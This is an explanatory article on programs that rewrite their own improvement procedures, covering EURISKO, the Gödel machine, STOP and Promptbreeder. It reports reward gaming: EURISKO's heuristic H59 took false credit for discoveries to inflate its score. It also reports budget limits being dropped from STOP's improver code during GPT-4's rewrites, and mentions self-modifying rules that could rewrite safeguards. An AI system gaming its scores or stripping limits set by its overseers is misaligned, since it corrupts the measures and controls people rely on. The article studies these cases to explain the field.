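# Language-model programs that rewrite their own improvement procedure

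## Programs that improve their own improver: the idea and its history before language models

A language model such as GPT-4 can write and revise computer code, so a program that calls one can improve other programs. Because the calling program is also code, it can work on improving itself too. Researchers have built such systems since 2023, usually under the name recursive self-improvement, an idea that goes back to the 1960s. These systems rewrite the code around the language model, including the code that does the improving, but don't change the model itself.

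The simplest version of the idea fits on a page. Suppose a program divides the nodes of a network into two groups, trying to make as many links as possible run between the groups, but does it badly. A second program gives a language model the first program's source code and a description of how solutions are scored, and asks for better versions. It runs and scores each version and returns the best one. Nothing in this second program is specific to networks. It needs only some code, a way of scoring that code and access to a language model, so it can also be given its own source code, provided somebody supplies a way of scoring it. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) had such a program rewrite itself and scored each rewrite by how well it improved other programs.

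A few terms make this precise. A scaffold is ordinary code that calls a language model one or more times and combines its answers. A fixed model is a language model whose weights (the numbers that training sets) do not change during the experiment. The utility is the function that scores a solution to a task; for the network program it could be the share of links that run between the groups. An improver takes a program and a utility and returns a program that ought to score better. Zelikman and colleagues write this as

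s′ = I(u, s, L)

where I is the improver, u the utility, s the starting solution, L the language model and s′ the result. Ideally u(s′) is far above u(s), though nothing in the definition forces it to be.

An improver needs a score of its own before anyone can improve it, and nobody can read its quality off the source code. The answer is to put it to work. Its meta-utility is the average score of the solutions it produces on a set of tasks D:

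û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D.

A round is one pass in which the current improver produces its successor. The run starts with a human-written seed improver, I₀, and round t produces I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L). The old improver, I_{t−1}, is both the program making the improvement and the program being improved. Some later systems instead divide the code into a task agent, which solves the task, and a meta agent, which edits agents, including itself where the designers allow it.

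If an improver tries twenty rewrites and keeps the one that scores highest, part of that score is probably luck, and part may come from code that suits the scored tasks but few others. Researchers therefore try to report results on held-out tasks, which are tasks they didn't use to choose which changes to keep.

### Three claims and two experiments

Discussions of self-improvement often conflate three claims. The first is that the product got better, for example that the network program divides networks better after ten rounds than it did at the start. The second is that the improver got better, meaning that a later improver produces better results than an earlier one from the same start and with the same budget. The difference between their results is the improver gain. The third and most ambitious claim is compounding, which means that improver gains grow from round to round. A rising product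 score does not establish an improver gain, because an unchanged improver can also raise the score by continuing to work.

Invented figures can show how the claims differ. Suppose a seed improver and its two successors each start with the same network program, which scores 40, and get the same number of model calls. If all three raise the score to 50, the product has improved but the improver has not. If they raise it to 50, 54 and 56, the improver has gained in each round, but the gains are shrinking, from 4 points to 2. Scores of 50, 54 and 62 would show compounding, at least over two rounds. The scale also matters, because on a test with a maximum score of 100, going from 96 to 98 halves the remaining errors, and whether that gain is small or large depends on what the score is for.

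Those figures come from an imaginary swap test. In a swap test, the experimenter runs the earlier and later improvers on identical starting programs, with the same model and budget, and compares the results. The budget has to include every model call and evaluation. Otherwise, a later improver that makes five times as many calls may produce better results for that reason alone.

The frozen-improver control measures how much a run gained from letting the improver change. The experimenter runs the process twice from the same seed, once with the improver allowed to change and once with it frozen, and compares the final results. This comparison can disagree with the swap test, because rewriting the improver takes model calls that the frozen run uses directly on the task. A system could therefore show a clear improver gain on the swap test and still finish behind its frozen counterpart.

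Zelikman and colleagues note that an improver that does better on ordinary tasks is not necessarily better at optimizing itself. A swap test on network programs does not measure skill at rewriting improvers. To measure that, the identical starting programs must also be improvers. Compounding is the hardest of the three claims to test because it depends on this skill.

### Good's argument and Lenat's EURISKO

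The best-known early statement of the idea, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), is about whole machines. The statistician I. J. Good defined an ultra-intelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could "design even better machines". Those machines could do the same, leading to what Good called an intelligence explosion.

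The first step is hard to dispute, because it follows largely from the definition. The explosion also requires each generation to be better at design than the last, by a margin that does not shrink, and the argument does not establish how large each improvement will be. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2017), in slides for a talk, lists Good's contribution under "informal remarks". A survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, likewise calls it a conceptual idea without an algorithm. Schmidhuber co-wrote that survey and did much of the later work in this history, so the two assessments are not independent, but they seem fair. Good's abstract moves quickly from better machines to a theory of how the brain holds memory and meaning.

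Douglas Lenat, at Stanford, took up the problem after his program, the Automated Mathematician (AM), stalled. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as "if a concept has few examples, try a more general version of it". By modifying and combining concepts, it arrived at numbers, arithmetic and primes. The journalist George Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that the share of new concepts that were worthwhile then fell from 62.5% to under 10%. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets did not suit the number theory that the program had moved into. AM could change its concepts but not its heuristics, so its method of improvement stayed fixed.

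EURISKO, which Lenat began in 1976, removed that restriction. The program stored each heuristic in the same format as any other concept, so heuristics could operate on heuristics (Lenat, 1983, *EURISKO*). In one episode, a heuristic recommended generalizing any operator with a good record. H12, another heuristic, had a good record, so EURISKO created a variant of it by replacing an AND in its trigger condition with an OR. The variant passed its preliminary relevance test far more often but was actually relevant no more often than the original, so EURISKO deleted it. It then wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have blocked the mistake. One of them, a rule never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, stayed in the program permanently.

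Getting this far took about six years, mostly because of the form of the code. AM defined mathematical concepts in a few lines of the programming language Lisp, and small random changes to these short definitions often gave another sensible concept. Heuristics could run to a page or more, and similar changes to them produced rubbish. Lenat split each heuristic into many small labelled fields, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and useful variants began to appear. He also wanted EURISKO to revise its own control code, the loop that chose what to work on next, but he reports that this "has always resulted in bugs". Ren and colleagues argue that language models ease this problem because a model that can read code proposes far fewer senseless edits than random mutation does.

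EURISKO's most famous failure was a heuristic that took credit for discoveries it had not made. H59, one of the first heuristics the program synthesized, quickly rose to a worth of almost 999, close to the maximum. Lenat and his colleagues could not see why it was so good until they watched it closely and found that whenever a new conjecture received a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The rules could rewrite any safeguard written as ordinary EURISKO code, so Lenat added a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. Another heuristic was a rule that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. Early on, this heuristic happened to be applied to itself and was deleted.

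There is suggestive but uncontrolled evidence that EURISKO's improver got better. Lenat used the program to design fleets for a national tournament of the war game Traveller, and won in 1981 and 1982. The organizers changed the rules before the second contest and published the final version only about a week ahead. Lenat told Johnson that a week would not have been enough in the first year, but that by the second, EURISKO had general heuristics that still applied. This looks like a gain in the improver, since the later program reached a winning design in less time. But the task had changed, and Lenat had another year's experience. He also intervened during the runs. Every twelve hours or so of machine time, he went through the results, deleting heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. He credited the 1981 win about 60% to himself and 40% to the program.

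A simulation of biological evolution comes closer to a controlled comparison. Lenat says the organisms made almost no progress under random mutation but progressed rapidly once learned heuristics guided the mutations, though he gives no figures. In mathematics, about 500 hours of running produced only 11 valuable specific heuristics, and Lenat thought none of them were powerful for set theory or number theory.

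### Learning how to learn

Schmidhuber took EURISKO as one of his starting points. His diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), proposed that a learning system should treat every problem as at least two problems: solving it, and improving the strategies used to solve it. Improving the strategies is itself a problem, so it divides in the same way, with no natural level at which to stop. To escape this regress, the thesis proposed applying some initial strategies to themselves and letting selection improve them.

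One form of this used genetic programming, which keeps a population of programs, varies them, and lets the higher-scoring ones produce the next generation. In ordinary genetic programming, a person writes the procedure that varies the programs. In his thesis, Schmidhuber made that procedure an evolving program too, varied by programs at a further level, and so on upwards. He later called this "Meta-Evolution" in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn* (Schmidhuber, 2020). He also built a small self-modifying language in the thesis for a second approach. He reports in the thesis abstract that the experiments show no concrete case of self-reference, and that the computers available were clearly too weak to make one likely in reasonable time.

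By 1994 Schmidhuber had a version that kept or discarded changes based on evidence. The learner's policy, the program that decided what it did, included the instructions for modifying that policy. A routine later named the success-story algorithm periodically undid past self-modifications that had not led to faster reward. It measured reward from each modification up to the present, because an early change can pay off only through the later changes it makes possible. The method worked in experiments, but a good record of reward is only statistical evidence that a change is useful. Schmidhuber gives this as his motive for the next step, a machine that would have to prove a change useful before making it.

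### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a mathematical construction centred on a rule for when a program may rewrite itself. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown how formal statements can refer to themselves.

The machine begins with software p, which has two parts that run side by side. One is an ordinary problem solver, possibly a poor one, that deals with the outside world, and the other is a proof searcher. The designer also gives the machine a set of axioms in formal logic. These describe what every hardware instruction does and the resources it uses, what the designer assumes about the environment, the laws of probability, the initial text of p, and the utility u. In the standard case, u is the expected sum of all rewards from now to the end of the machine's life. Schmidhuber argues that a program can contain a complete description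 of itself without circularity, because programs that print their own source already do.

The proof searcher runs many small programs, called proof techniques, that output proofs. They can extend a proof only through a few built-in instructions, such as adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording an observed part of the machine's own memory, so they cannot add an invalid step. Most of the running time goes to short techniques, because each technique w has a starting probability P(w) that shrinks exponentially with its length. In phase i, the searcher runs every technique with P(w) of at least 2^(−i) for up to 2^i · P(w) steps. Each new phase doubles every technique's step limit and admits longer techniques.

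A proof technique can also write a candidate rewrite into memory, a program called switchprog. What the searcher wants is a proof of one particular statement about it, the target theorem:

u(run switchprog at time t₁) > u(carry on with p at time t₁).

Once a technique proves this, a checking routine makes sure that t₁ has not already passed and then runs switchprog, which may overwrite any part of p, including the proof searcher. The proof need not calculate either utility exactly. For example, it may be easy to show that doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher will save more than the brief time needed to make the change.

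Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite accepted in this way is globally optimal. The right-hand side of the inequality, the utility of carrying on with p, takes into account every rewrite that further searching would find and carry out. Suppose the searcher has found a way to double the speed of some routine, and a little more searching would turn up a way to triple it. If waiting for the second rewrite were worth more than switching now, the target theorem for the first would be false, and sound axioms would not yield a proof of it. So the machine cannot accept a small improvement that rules out a larger one worth waiting for. Because utility runs to the end of the machine's life, a proof that a rewrite is useful also takes into account how the rewritten machine will go on to rewrite itself.

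"Optimal" here is relative to the utility, the axioms, the available resources and the proof searcher that the machine started with. A better rewrite may exist that this searcher would never find. The proofs also describe the real machine only as accurately as the axioms do. Schmidhuber grants that physical hardware makes errors, and suggests that a realistic version would prove statements that hold with some probability.

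Gödel's incompleteness theorem is one of several obstacles to finding useful proofs in practice. Any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove. Schmidhuber plays this down, remarking that where no proof exists, humans cannot do much either. But programmers adopt changes every day because they tested well, without proof, and the machine's rule forbids this.

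The time needed to search for a proof is a more immediate obstacle. If some technique w would produce the needed proof in f steps, the searcher may need on the order of f/P(w) steps to get there, where P(w) is the technique's probability. With 50 possible instructions, a technique 20 instructions long has a probability of 1 in 50^20, which multiplies the time by about 10^34. This factor is a constant in the theory, so the usual notation for running times omits it. Schmidhuber criticizes earlier designs for the same problem, putting their constant slowdowns at typically far more than 10^1000. He points out that a Gödel machine could reduce its own slowdown by rewriting its searcher, though the unimproved searcher must still find the first such rewrite. He ends his paper by asking which useful theorems a designer should supply at the start to spare the machine that search.

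A much stronger theorem prover would help with the search, but somebody would still have to write the axioms. For a program whose success depends on a language model, the target theorem would have to relate changes in a prompt's wording to changes in the quality of the code the model returns. The model's weights are a finite list of numbers, so a formal description is possible in principle. But the proof would also need assumptions about which tasks will arrive, and a chain of reasoning from billions of weights to the average quality of answers. Running the model on some tasks and looking at the scores takes far less effort.

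### Scores in place of proofs

Systems built on language models keep a rewrite if it scores well, without requiring a proof that it is an improvement. In this respect they are closer to EURISKO and the success-story algorithm than to the Gödel machine of 2003, but with a language model proposing the changes. Zelikman and colleagues cite the Gödel machine as the first rigorous formalization of recursive self-improvement and say that they do not try to prove their own improvements optimal. Their definitions treat both the language model and the utility as black boxes, which a program can run but not inspect.

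Replacing proof with testing makes self-rewriting possible for programs that nobody can describe in axioms, but an accepted change may not be an improvement, because a meta-utility is an average over a limited number of tasks and the model answers differently each time. More tasks reduce this problem, and Zelikman and colleagues give conditions under which doing well on the sampled tasks means doing nearly as well on the whole distribution they came from. This statistical assurance about average scores on similar tasks is far weaker than a theorem about the best available rewrite.

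A Gödel machine may change its utility function only after proving that the change is good by the standard of the old one. This is Schmidhuber's answer to the objection that the machine could simply adopt a function that promises large rewards for nothing. A system that relies on measured scores instead of proofs has no such safeguard unless its designers build one, as Lenat had to after H59.

The loss most relevant to recursion is that a meta-utility does not directly measure the improvers that an improver will go on to write. It measures how well the improver handles a set of tasks today, whereas the target theorem covers every later self-modification that a rewrite would lead to. To connect current performance to future self-improvement, Zelikman and colleagues rely on what they call an intuition that a program good at improving other code is more likely to be a good scaffold in general,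 and therefore more likely to be good at improving itself.

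## The Self-Taught Optimizer, 2023: how it works

The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, consists of a seed improver about twenty lines long, a function that scores improvers, and a loop that gives the current improver its own source code to improve. Eric Zelikman, Eliana Lorch, Lester Mackey and Adam Kalai developed it, largely at Microsoft Research. Their main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the fixed model.

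Zelikman and colleagues define a task as a pair (u, s), where u is a utility and s is a starting solution. Self-improvement is then another such task, (û, I), where û is the meta-utility and I is the improver's own code.

The improver receives each utility in two forms, a function and a description string. The improver is an ordinary program, so it can call the function to get a number. The language model can't, so the improver pastes the description, usually a tidied version of the function's source code, into the prompt. When the description was in plain English instead, GPT-4 produced non-trivial improvements less often.

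The description of the meta-utility shows that an improver's score is the average score of the programs it produces, but it deliberately omits what those programs are for. GPT-4 therefore can't directly tailor a new improver to the task that will decide its score. It has to propose something that looks useful for improving code in general.

### The seed improver

The seed improver sends GPT-4 the same prompt several times. The prompt describes the model as an expert computer scientist who is good at optimizing algorithms. It includes the current solution, the description string, and a request for an improved solution that is "novel and non-trivial", and ends with the instruction "First, propose an idea, then implement it." The program sets the model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, to 0.7, so the same prompt produces different proposals. It then extracts the code from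 each reply, scores it with the utility, and returns the code with the highest score.

Zelikman and colleagues kept the prompt short partly to save money and partly because, when the improver works on itself, its prompt becomes part of the code inside the prompt. A complicated template is easy to get wrong when it is nested inside a copy of itself. They tried several wordings and chose the one that seemed to get the most novel ideas from GPT-4.

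In Zelikman and colleagues' code, the seed improver chooses only among the new proposals, so it returns the best of them even if they are all worse than the original solution. An earlier draft of the seed fell back on the original, but only if no proposal scored above zero. Because the selection rule is part of the improver's code, GPT-4 could change it, and some of the improvers it wrote include the original solution among the candidates.

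The seed also can't produce a program longer than the language model's maximum reply, because it returns code from a single reply. Its successors can exceed this limit by making several calls and joining the results.

### One round, step by step

The main experiment used a task called learning parity with noise. A program receives strings of ten bits, each with a label showing whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. Some labels are wrong. The program has to work out enough about the subset to label new strings correctly. The starting solution was a simple program based on random sampling.

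The first round then goes as follows:

1. The loop calls the seed improver, passing it the meta-utility as the utility and the seed's own source code as the starting solution.
2. The seed fills in its prompt template. Its own code goes where the solution belongs, and the description of the meta-utility goes where the score function belongs. It sends six copies of the prompt to GPT-4.
3. GPT-4 returns six replies, each containing a candidate improver.
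4. The seed calls the meta-utility on each candidate. The meta-utility runs the candidate on the parity task five times. In each run, the candidate writes its own prompts to GPT-4, chooses among the replies in its own way, and returns a parity program, which the parity utility scores. The candidate's meta-utility is the average of the five scores.
5. The seed returns the candidate with the highest average. This is I₁.

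In the second round, I₁ replaces the seed, so its search method determines which candidates are generated and which one is selected. For example, if GPT-4 wrote I₁ as a beam search, which keeps several of the best solutions so far and tries to develop each of them further, the second round is a beam search over improvers. The procedure becomes recursive in this round, because the first round alone is no different from using a fixed program to improve some other piece of code.

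The loop runs for a preset number of rounds and returns the last improver, which isn't necessarily the best one. Nothing outside the improver compares I₁ with the seed, or I₂ with I₁. If a poor improver is selected because of a lucky score, it produces the next improver, and Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that this can lead to further deterioration. They also note that the loop carries only one improver forward, where some approaches would benefit from a population. An improver could keep a population internally, but they expect carrying only one forward to bias the search.

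### Budgets and cost

Without limits, the easiest way to improve an improver would be to have it call GPT-4 more often. The experiments therefore set budgets at each level. In the version of the meta-utility description that Zelikman and colleagues print, each of the five test runs allows the candidate improver at most six calls to the language model, with at most six replies per call. That version also lets an improver working on improvers call the meta-utility up to 37 times (6 × 6 + 1), which is enough to score every reply and the starting solution once.

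The researchers first wrote the limits into the seed improver's prompt. This put them inside the code that GPT-4 was rewriting, and they disappeared in later rounds. The researchers then moved the limits to the description string, which the improver receives from outside. This solved the problem but separated the limits from the code under revision, so the model might attend to them less.

Costs multiply because the only way to score an improver is to run it. Zelikman and colleagues give the cost of a round as roughly

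(budget for u + budget for L) × budget for û,

where each budget is the number of times an improver may use that function. Every call to the meta-utility can use up a full allowance of model calls and task evaluations.

Under the printed budgets, if the seed compares six candidates that behave like itself, it needs 6 replies to write them and 6 × 5 × 6 = 180 to test them, 186 in all. If a later improver and the candidates it tests all use their whole allowance, the total is 36 + 37 × 5 × 36 = 6,696 replies, or 36 times as many. These totals are calculated from the description. In practice, the researchers report about 3,000 GPT-4 calls per round in each run.

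The seed requests only six of the 36 replies that the description permits. A successor could score higher just by requesting more, which would be a real improvement for a user whose budget already covers them.

Zelikman and his co-authors regard the whole run as "pre-optimization", done once before using the finished improver on many tasks. At 3,000 calls per round, four rounds use 12,000 calls. If a call means one reply, the finished improver would use as many calls at full budget on about 330 tasks. The method makes economic sense only for somebody who has at least a few hundred tasks to improve, with utilities that take little computation.

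### Can a parity score pick out a good improver of improvers?

The meta-utility scores an improver on how good its parity programs are, but the loop then uses the highest-scoring improver to write new improvers. The method works only if skill at the first task carries over to the second. Zelikman and colleagues' intuition is that a program good at improving other code is probably a good scaffold in general. They also suggest that selecting for gains over one round may lead to gains over several.

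The assumption has some merit. Both jobs involve asking a language model for better code and choosing among its answers, so a better way of choosing should help with both. GPT-4 also doesn't see the parity task while it rewrites the improver, so it has little opportunity to write tricks that work only for parity.

But improving an improver differs from improving a parity program, which is short and self-contained. An improver is longer and contains prompts, budget checks and calls to a language model, any of which a careless edit can break. The researchers saw this with GPT-3.5, a weaker model, which sometimes proposed improvers that replaced random bits of text in the code, with a small probability for each line. Short parity programs often survived these edits but the improver's own code did not, and the meta-utility is least informative about this kind of damage.

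Testing candidates directly on the second job, improving improvers, would take far more calls. Each candidate would have to write an improver and have it scored with the meta-utility, which amounts to a full round. At 3,000 calls a round, testing six candidates once each would take about 18,000 calls, and running each test five times, as the experiments do for parity, would take 90,000.

### Defining recursive quality with a coin

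Apart from cost, it is hard to define what makes a program good at improving improvers. Such a program writes good improvers, but if "good" includes being good at improving improvers, the definition depends on itself. Zelikman and colleagues avoid this circularity in an appendix.

*Self-Taught Optimizer* switches to a slightly simpler kind of program, a maximizer M, which takes a utility u but no starting solution and returns a solution, M(u). Maximizers and improvers are interchangeable, because a maximizer becomes an improver by ignoring the starting solution, and an improver becomes a maximizer if the utility includes a starting solution. The ordinary meta-utility of a maximizer, ũ(M), is the average of u(M(u)) over a set of tasks.

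Now imagine tossing a coin that lands heads with probability λ. On heads, M goes to work on the ordinary tasks, and its score there is the result. On tails, M first writes a new maximizer, and the coin decides again what to do with that one. In symbols:

u^λ(M) = ũ(M) with probability λ,

u^λ(M) = u^λ(M(u^λ)) with probability 1 − λ.

The definition of u^λ has u^λ on both sides, but it works like a program that calls itself. Each toss can end the process, and the score is then performance on ordinary tasks. A maximizer's score under u^λ therefore depends on how well it solves tasks, how well the maximizers it writes solve tasks, how well the maximizers those write solve tasks, and so on, with less weight on each longer chain.

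The expected number of maximizer calls in the chain, including the final one on the ordinary tasks, is 1/λ. For λ = 0.25 that makes four calls, so an average of three rewrites come before the ordinary tasks. The chance of no rewrites is 0.25, of exactly one is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19, of exactly two is about 0.14, and of three or more is about 0.42. A smaller λ makes long chains more likely. With λ = 1, the coin always lands heads and u^λ is the ordinary meta-utility.

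The experiments used the improver version of the λ = 1 case instead of u^λ, so an improver got no credit for the improvers it went on to write. Zelikman and colleagues say that a measure covering both jobs takes more computation to evaluate, and a short calculation suggests that with no time limit the expected number of evaluations can be infinite. The figure of 1/λ counts only the main chain. Whenever M writes a new maximizer, it also has to score several candidates by u^λ, which means tossing more coins. If M scores six candidates, as the seed improver does, then tails leads to seven further evaluations, six for the candidates and one for the winner. At λ = 0.25, each evaluation leads on average to 0.75 × 7 = 5.25 more, each of which leads on average to another 5.25. The appendix assumes a fixed limit on every program's running time, so the process would stop, but in most cases only because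 time had run out.

A program that returns itself when asked to improve itself may still be a bad optimizer, even though it appears to have nothing left to improve. Zelikman and colleagues describe a maximizer with M = M(u^λ) as a quine of sorts, after the term for a program that outputs its own source code, and warn that it "may equally well be a minimizer". The equation requires only that the program reproduce itself, so a program that always looks for the worst solution could also satisfy it. The seed is the only part of the framework that favours high scores over low ones.

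An improver that always returns its starting solution reproduces itself perfectly and improves nothing. Some of the GPT-3.5 runs got stuck this way. When most proposals did harm, an improver that accidentally returned the original solution could score best in a round, and progress stopped. A run that has settled down may therefore have found a very good improver or one that does nothing, and the only way to tell is to check its scores on tasks.

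### How many tasks would be enough?

Even for ordinary tasks, the meta-utility is only an estimate. What Zelikman and colleagues ultimately care about is ū(I), the expected score on a task drawn at random from the whole distribution, and û(I) is the average over the n tasks they happen to have. Among many candidates, one may have the highest û because it suits those n tasks. The appendix proves a bound on this error, for utilities between 0 and 1. If the tasks are independent draws from the distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ, û(I) and ū(I) differ by less than

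ε = √((l ln|Σ| + ln(1/δ)) / n)

for every improver up to l characters long, where |Σ| is the number of different symbols a program can contain. An improver that comes out best on û is then within 2ε of the truly best one.

Rearranging gives the number of tasks needed, n = (l ln|Σ| + ln(1/δ)) / ε². For improvers of up to 2,000 characters over 100 symbols, with an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the numerator is 2,000 × 4.605 + 3.0, or about 9,213. Dividing by 0.01 gives roughly 920,000 independent tasks. This number is calculated from the formula, and the researchers don't put values into it themselves.

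The main experiment used five copies of one task. GPT-4 answers differently each time, so five runs average out some of that variation, but the copies provide no information about other tasks. Treating them as five independent draws and putting n = 5 into the formula gives an error of about 43 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The comparison is stricter than necessary because the bound covers all 100^2,000 possible strings at once, nearly all of them gibberish that no language model would write. For a single improver chosen before anyone draws the tasks, the standard inequality behind the proof requires only about 185 tasks at the same error and confidence. For the six candidates of the first round, which GPT-4 writes without knowing any scores, it requires about 275. From the second round on, the candidates depend on which improver won earlier on the same tasks, so this simple calculation no longer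 applies. Even 185 is far more than five, so the theory can't guarantee that the improvers work outside parity. That has to be tested by running them on other tasks, which the researchers also did.

The appendix describes scoring each candidate on one newly drawn task, which reduces the number of tasks needed to 37 for a search that makes 37 evaluations. The search never reuses a task, so it can't adapt to a fixed set, but each score is noisier. The main experiment had only the parity task to draw from.

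### Promptbreeder: evolving the instructions for change

A few days before the Self-Taught Optimizer appeared, a team at Google DeepMind published a system that applies the same idea to prompts. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) evolves task-prompts, instructions that precede a question and help a language model answer it. To change a task-prompt P, the system puts a mutation-prompt M in front of it, such as "Make a variant of the prompt", and the language model writes the new version: P′ = LLM(M + P). The system changes mutation-prompts in the same way, by putting a hyper-mutation prompt H in front of M: M′ = LLM(H + M). H is always "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:".

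A typical run keeps a population of 50 units, each with two task-prompts and one mutation-prompt. The system picks two units and tests their task-prompts on a random batch of 100 training questions. It then overwrites the lower-scoring unit with a mutated copy of the higher-scoring one. It chooses each mutation method at random from nine, two of which produce a new mutation-prompt and immediately use it on the unit's task-prompt. Runs usually last 20 to 30 generations.

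So a mutation-prompt survives if the task-prompts paired with it produce good answers. After one run, Fernando and colleagues measured how often each mutation-prompt had turned a task-prompt into a better one. This is close to a direct score for an improver, but selection during the run didn't use this measure. Promptbreeder thus relies on much the same assumption as the Self-Taught Optimizer, that results on the task are a good enough guide to how well an improver makes changes.

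GPT-4 can replace the Self-Taught Optimizer's entire search procedure, including the rule for choosing a winner. Promptbreeder, by contrast, evolves only the wording of prompts. Its nine mutation methods, the contest between pairs and the hyper-mutation prompt all stay as the designers wrote them. Zelikman and colleagues note that Promptbreeder could improve the prompts inside a given scaffold but could not write or improve a scaffold.

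The Promptbreeder team ran an early version of the frozen-improver control by switching off the rewriting of mutation-prompts in one set of runs. Whenever the system would have rewritten a mutation-prompt, it changed a task-prompt in the ordinary way instead, so both versions had the same number of evaluations. These runs were smaller than the main ones, with a population of 10 and 200 evaluations. Fernando and colleagues tested several components this way on their mathematics datasets and on ETHOS, a collection of online comments for detecting hate speech. They report that removing any of the self-referential components hurt performance in nearly all cases. However, the greatest benefit came from the varied set of task-prompts that the system writes before evolution begins.

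On ETHOS, the researchers gave the system only the unhelpful description "Solve the Problem", and the full version reached 81.6%. When they removed the varied starting task-prompts, the varied starting mutation-prompts and the rewriting of mutation-prompts, the score fell to 68.7%. Restoring the rewriting added 1.7 points, restoring the varied mutation-prompts added another 3.3, and the varied task-prompts accounted for the remaining 7.9. Restoring the parts in a different order could change these gains, and the 1.7-point gain could easily be chance, since the researchers report no margins of error. Removing a method unrelated to mutation-prompts, in which the model works backwards from a correct answer to an instruction that might have produced it, lowered the score far more, to 64.6%.

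A later version of *Promptbreeder* added a baseline that only generates 2,000 starting prompts. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the baseline scored 65.5%, against 83.9% for the full system. On the other seven benchmarks, the full system led by between 0.3 and 4.3 points. Because the baseline removes evolution altogether, the comparison measures the gain from searching for better prompts, but not how much of that gain came from improving the search method. Even in the smaller runs with frozen mutation-prompts, the winner of each contest passed on its mutation-prompt along with its task-prompts. The system could therefore still spread the better original mutation-prompts through the population, and lacked only the ability to write new ones.

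## Strategies GPT-4 wrote into its own improver

The seed improver asks GPT-4 for several rewrites of a program, returns the best one and stops. Most of the improvers that GPT-4 wrote to replace it are search algorithms, which continue past the first round and use early results to decide what to try next. GPT-4 mostly took standard algorithms from computer science and added calls to a language model, sometimes in the wrong places.

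Zelikman and colleagues say that beam search was the most common strategy but give no counts. They describe strategies that GPT-4 proposed and turned into code, including some that did not score well enough for an improver to select as its successor. Some examples come from an earlier version of the seed improver. The paper includes the code for about a dozen strategies, which shows that several would not do what their names suggest.

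Any of these searches can be described by what the program remembers between steps (the state), how it produces a new candidate (the move), and how it uses the score. The score is always the utility.

| Strategy | State | Move | Use of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed improver | The original program | Ask the model for an improved version | Return the best reply |
| Beam search | The few best programs so far | Ask the model to improve each of them | Keep the best few at every step |
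| Genetic algorithm | A population of programs | Alter one program (mutation) or combine two (crossover) | Let higher-scoring programs survive or become parents |
| One function at a time | A program divided into functions | Ask for a new version of one function | Keep the new function if the whole program scores higher |
| Simulated annealing | One current program | Ask the model to improve it | Accept every improvement and, less and less often, a worse program |
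| Temperature schedule | The best program and the remaining budget | Ask for less varied replies as the budget runs out | Keep the best reply |
| Bandit | Several options, each with a score and a number of tries | Try the option with the best mix of high score and few tries | Update that option's record |

### Beam search

One of GPT-4's beam searches has two steps:

```
ask for 10 improved versions of the program   (temperature 0.9)
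keep the 3 with the highest scores
for each of the 3:
    ask for 5 further improvements            (temperature 0.4)
    keep the 2 with the highest scores
return the best of these 6
```

This takes 25 replies. The second prompt contains a program that the first step selected, so improvements can build on each other, whereas the seed's replies all start from the original program. Keeping three programs instead of one also helps when the top score was due to luck or the top program doesn't lead to further improvements.

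A longer version runs more steps and stores each program's score to avoid computing it again. But a utility like the parity score varies from one evaluation to the next, so a program that gets a lucky score keeps it for the rest of the search.

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, May 2023) presented a method closely related to GPT-4's beam search. A language model solves a problem in steps, and a surrounding program keeps the b partial solutions that the model judges most promising at each step. A survey, *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), describes this procedure as emulating beam search. GPT-4's beam search keeps complete programs and scores them by running them, rather than relying on the model's judgement.

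Yao and colleagues also measured the effect of a wider beam on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4 solved 45% of the games when the program kept one partial solution per step and 74% when it kept five, although keeping five takes more model calls.

### Genetic algorithms

Genetic algorithms were among GPT-4's most frequent proposals, but many of them could not have worked. One version mutates a program by giving each character a 5% chance of being replaced with a random lowercase letter. A 500-character program has less than a 1 in 10 billion chance of staying unchanged, and almost any such change outside a comment breaks it. For crossover, the algorithm cuts two programs at the same random character position and joins the start of one to the end of the other. Even if both pieces are intact, the second may use variables that the first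 never defined.

This version is worse than the seed. It starts with programs that GPT-4 wrote, some of them probably good, and then replaces them all with children damaged by random changes. EURISKO's early heuristics had the same trouble. If every child scores zero, which is likely, recent versions of Python raise an error at the next step, because the routine that picks parents in proportion to their scores can't work with all zeros.

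A local search that GPT-4 wrote has a similar flaw but does less damage. After asking for 25 rewrites, it takes the best program and tries replacing all the opening or all the closing round brackets with square ones, and vice versa. A syntax check rejects the broken results, so the step leaves the best program unchanged.

Other versions gave the language model the job of altering programs:

```
population = 10 programs written by the model
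repeat 10 times:
    make 10 children by splicing random pairs, line by line
    ask the model to improve each child
    population = the 10 best programs, old or new
return the best
```

The splicing here is as crude as before, but the result then goes back to the model, which can repair it. The old programs also remain candidates, so a bad generation wastes only model calls. However, the prompt for improving a child program leaves out the score function, so the model has to work without a stated measure of what counts as better.

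*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) provides direct evidence that a language model makes a better mutation operator than random change. The researchers put up to five bugs into a short function that computes the parity of four bits, then measured how often a single mutation repaired it. With all five bugs present, a standard random operator failed in all 100,000 attempts. A small language model trained on human code changes sometimes fixed all five at once, because it could make several related edits together.

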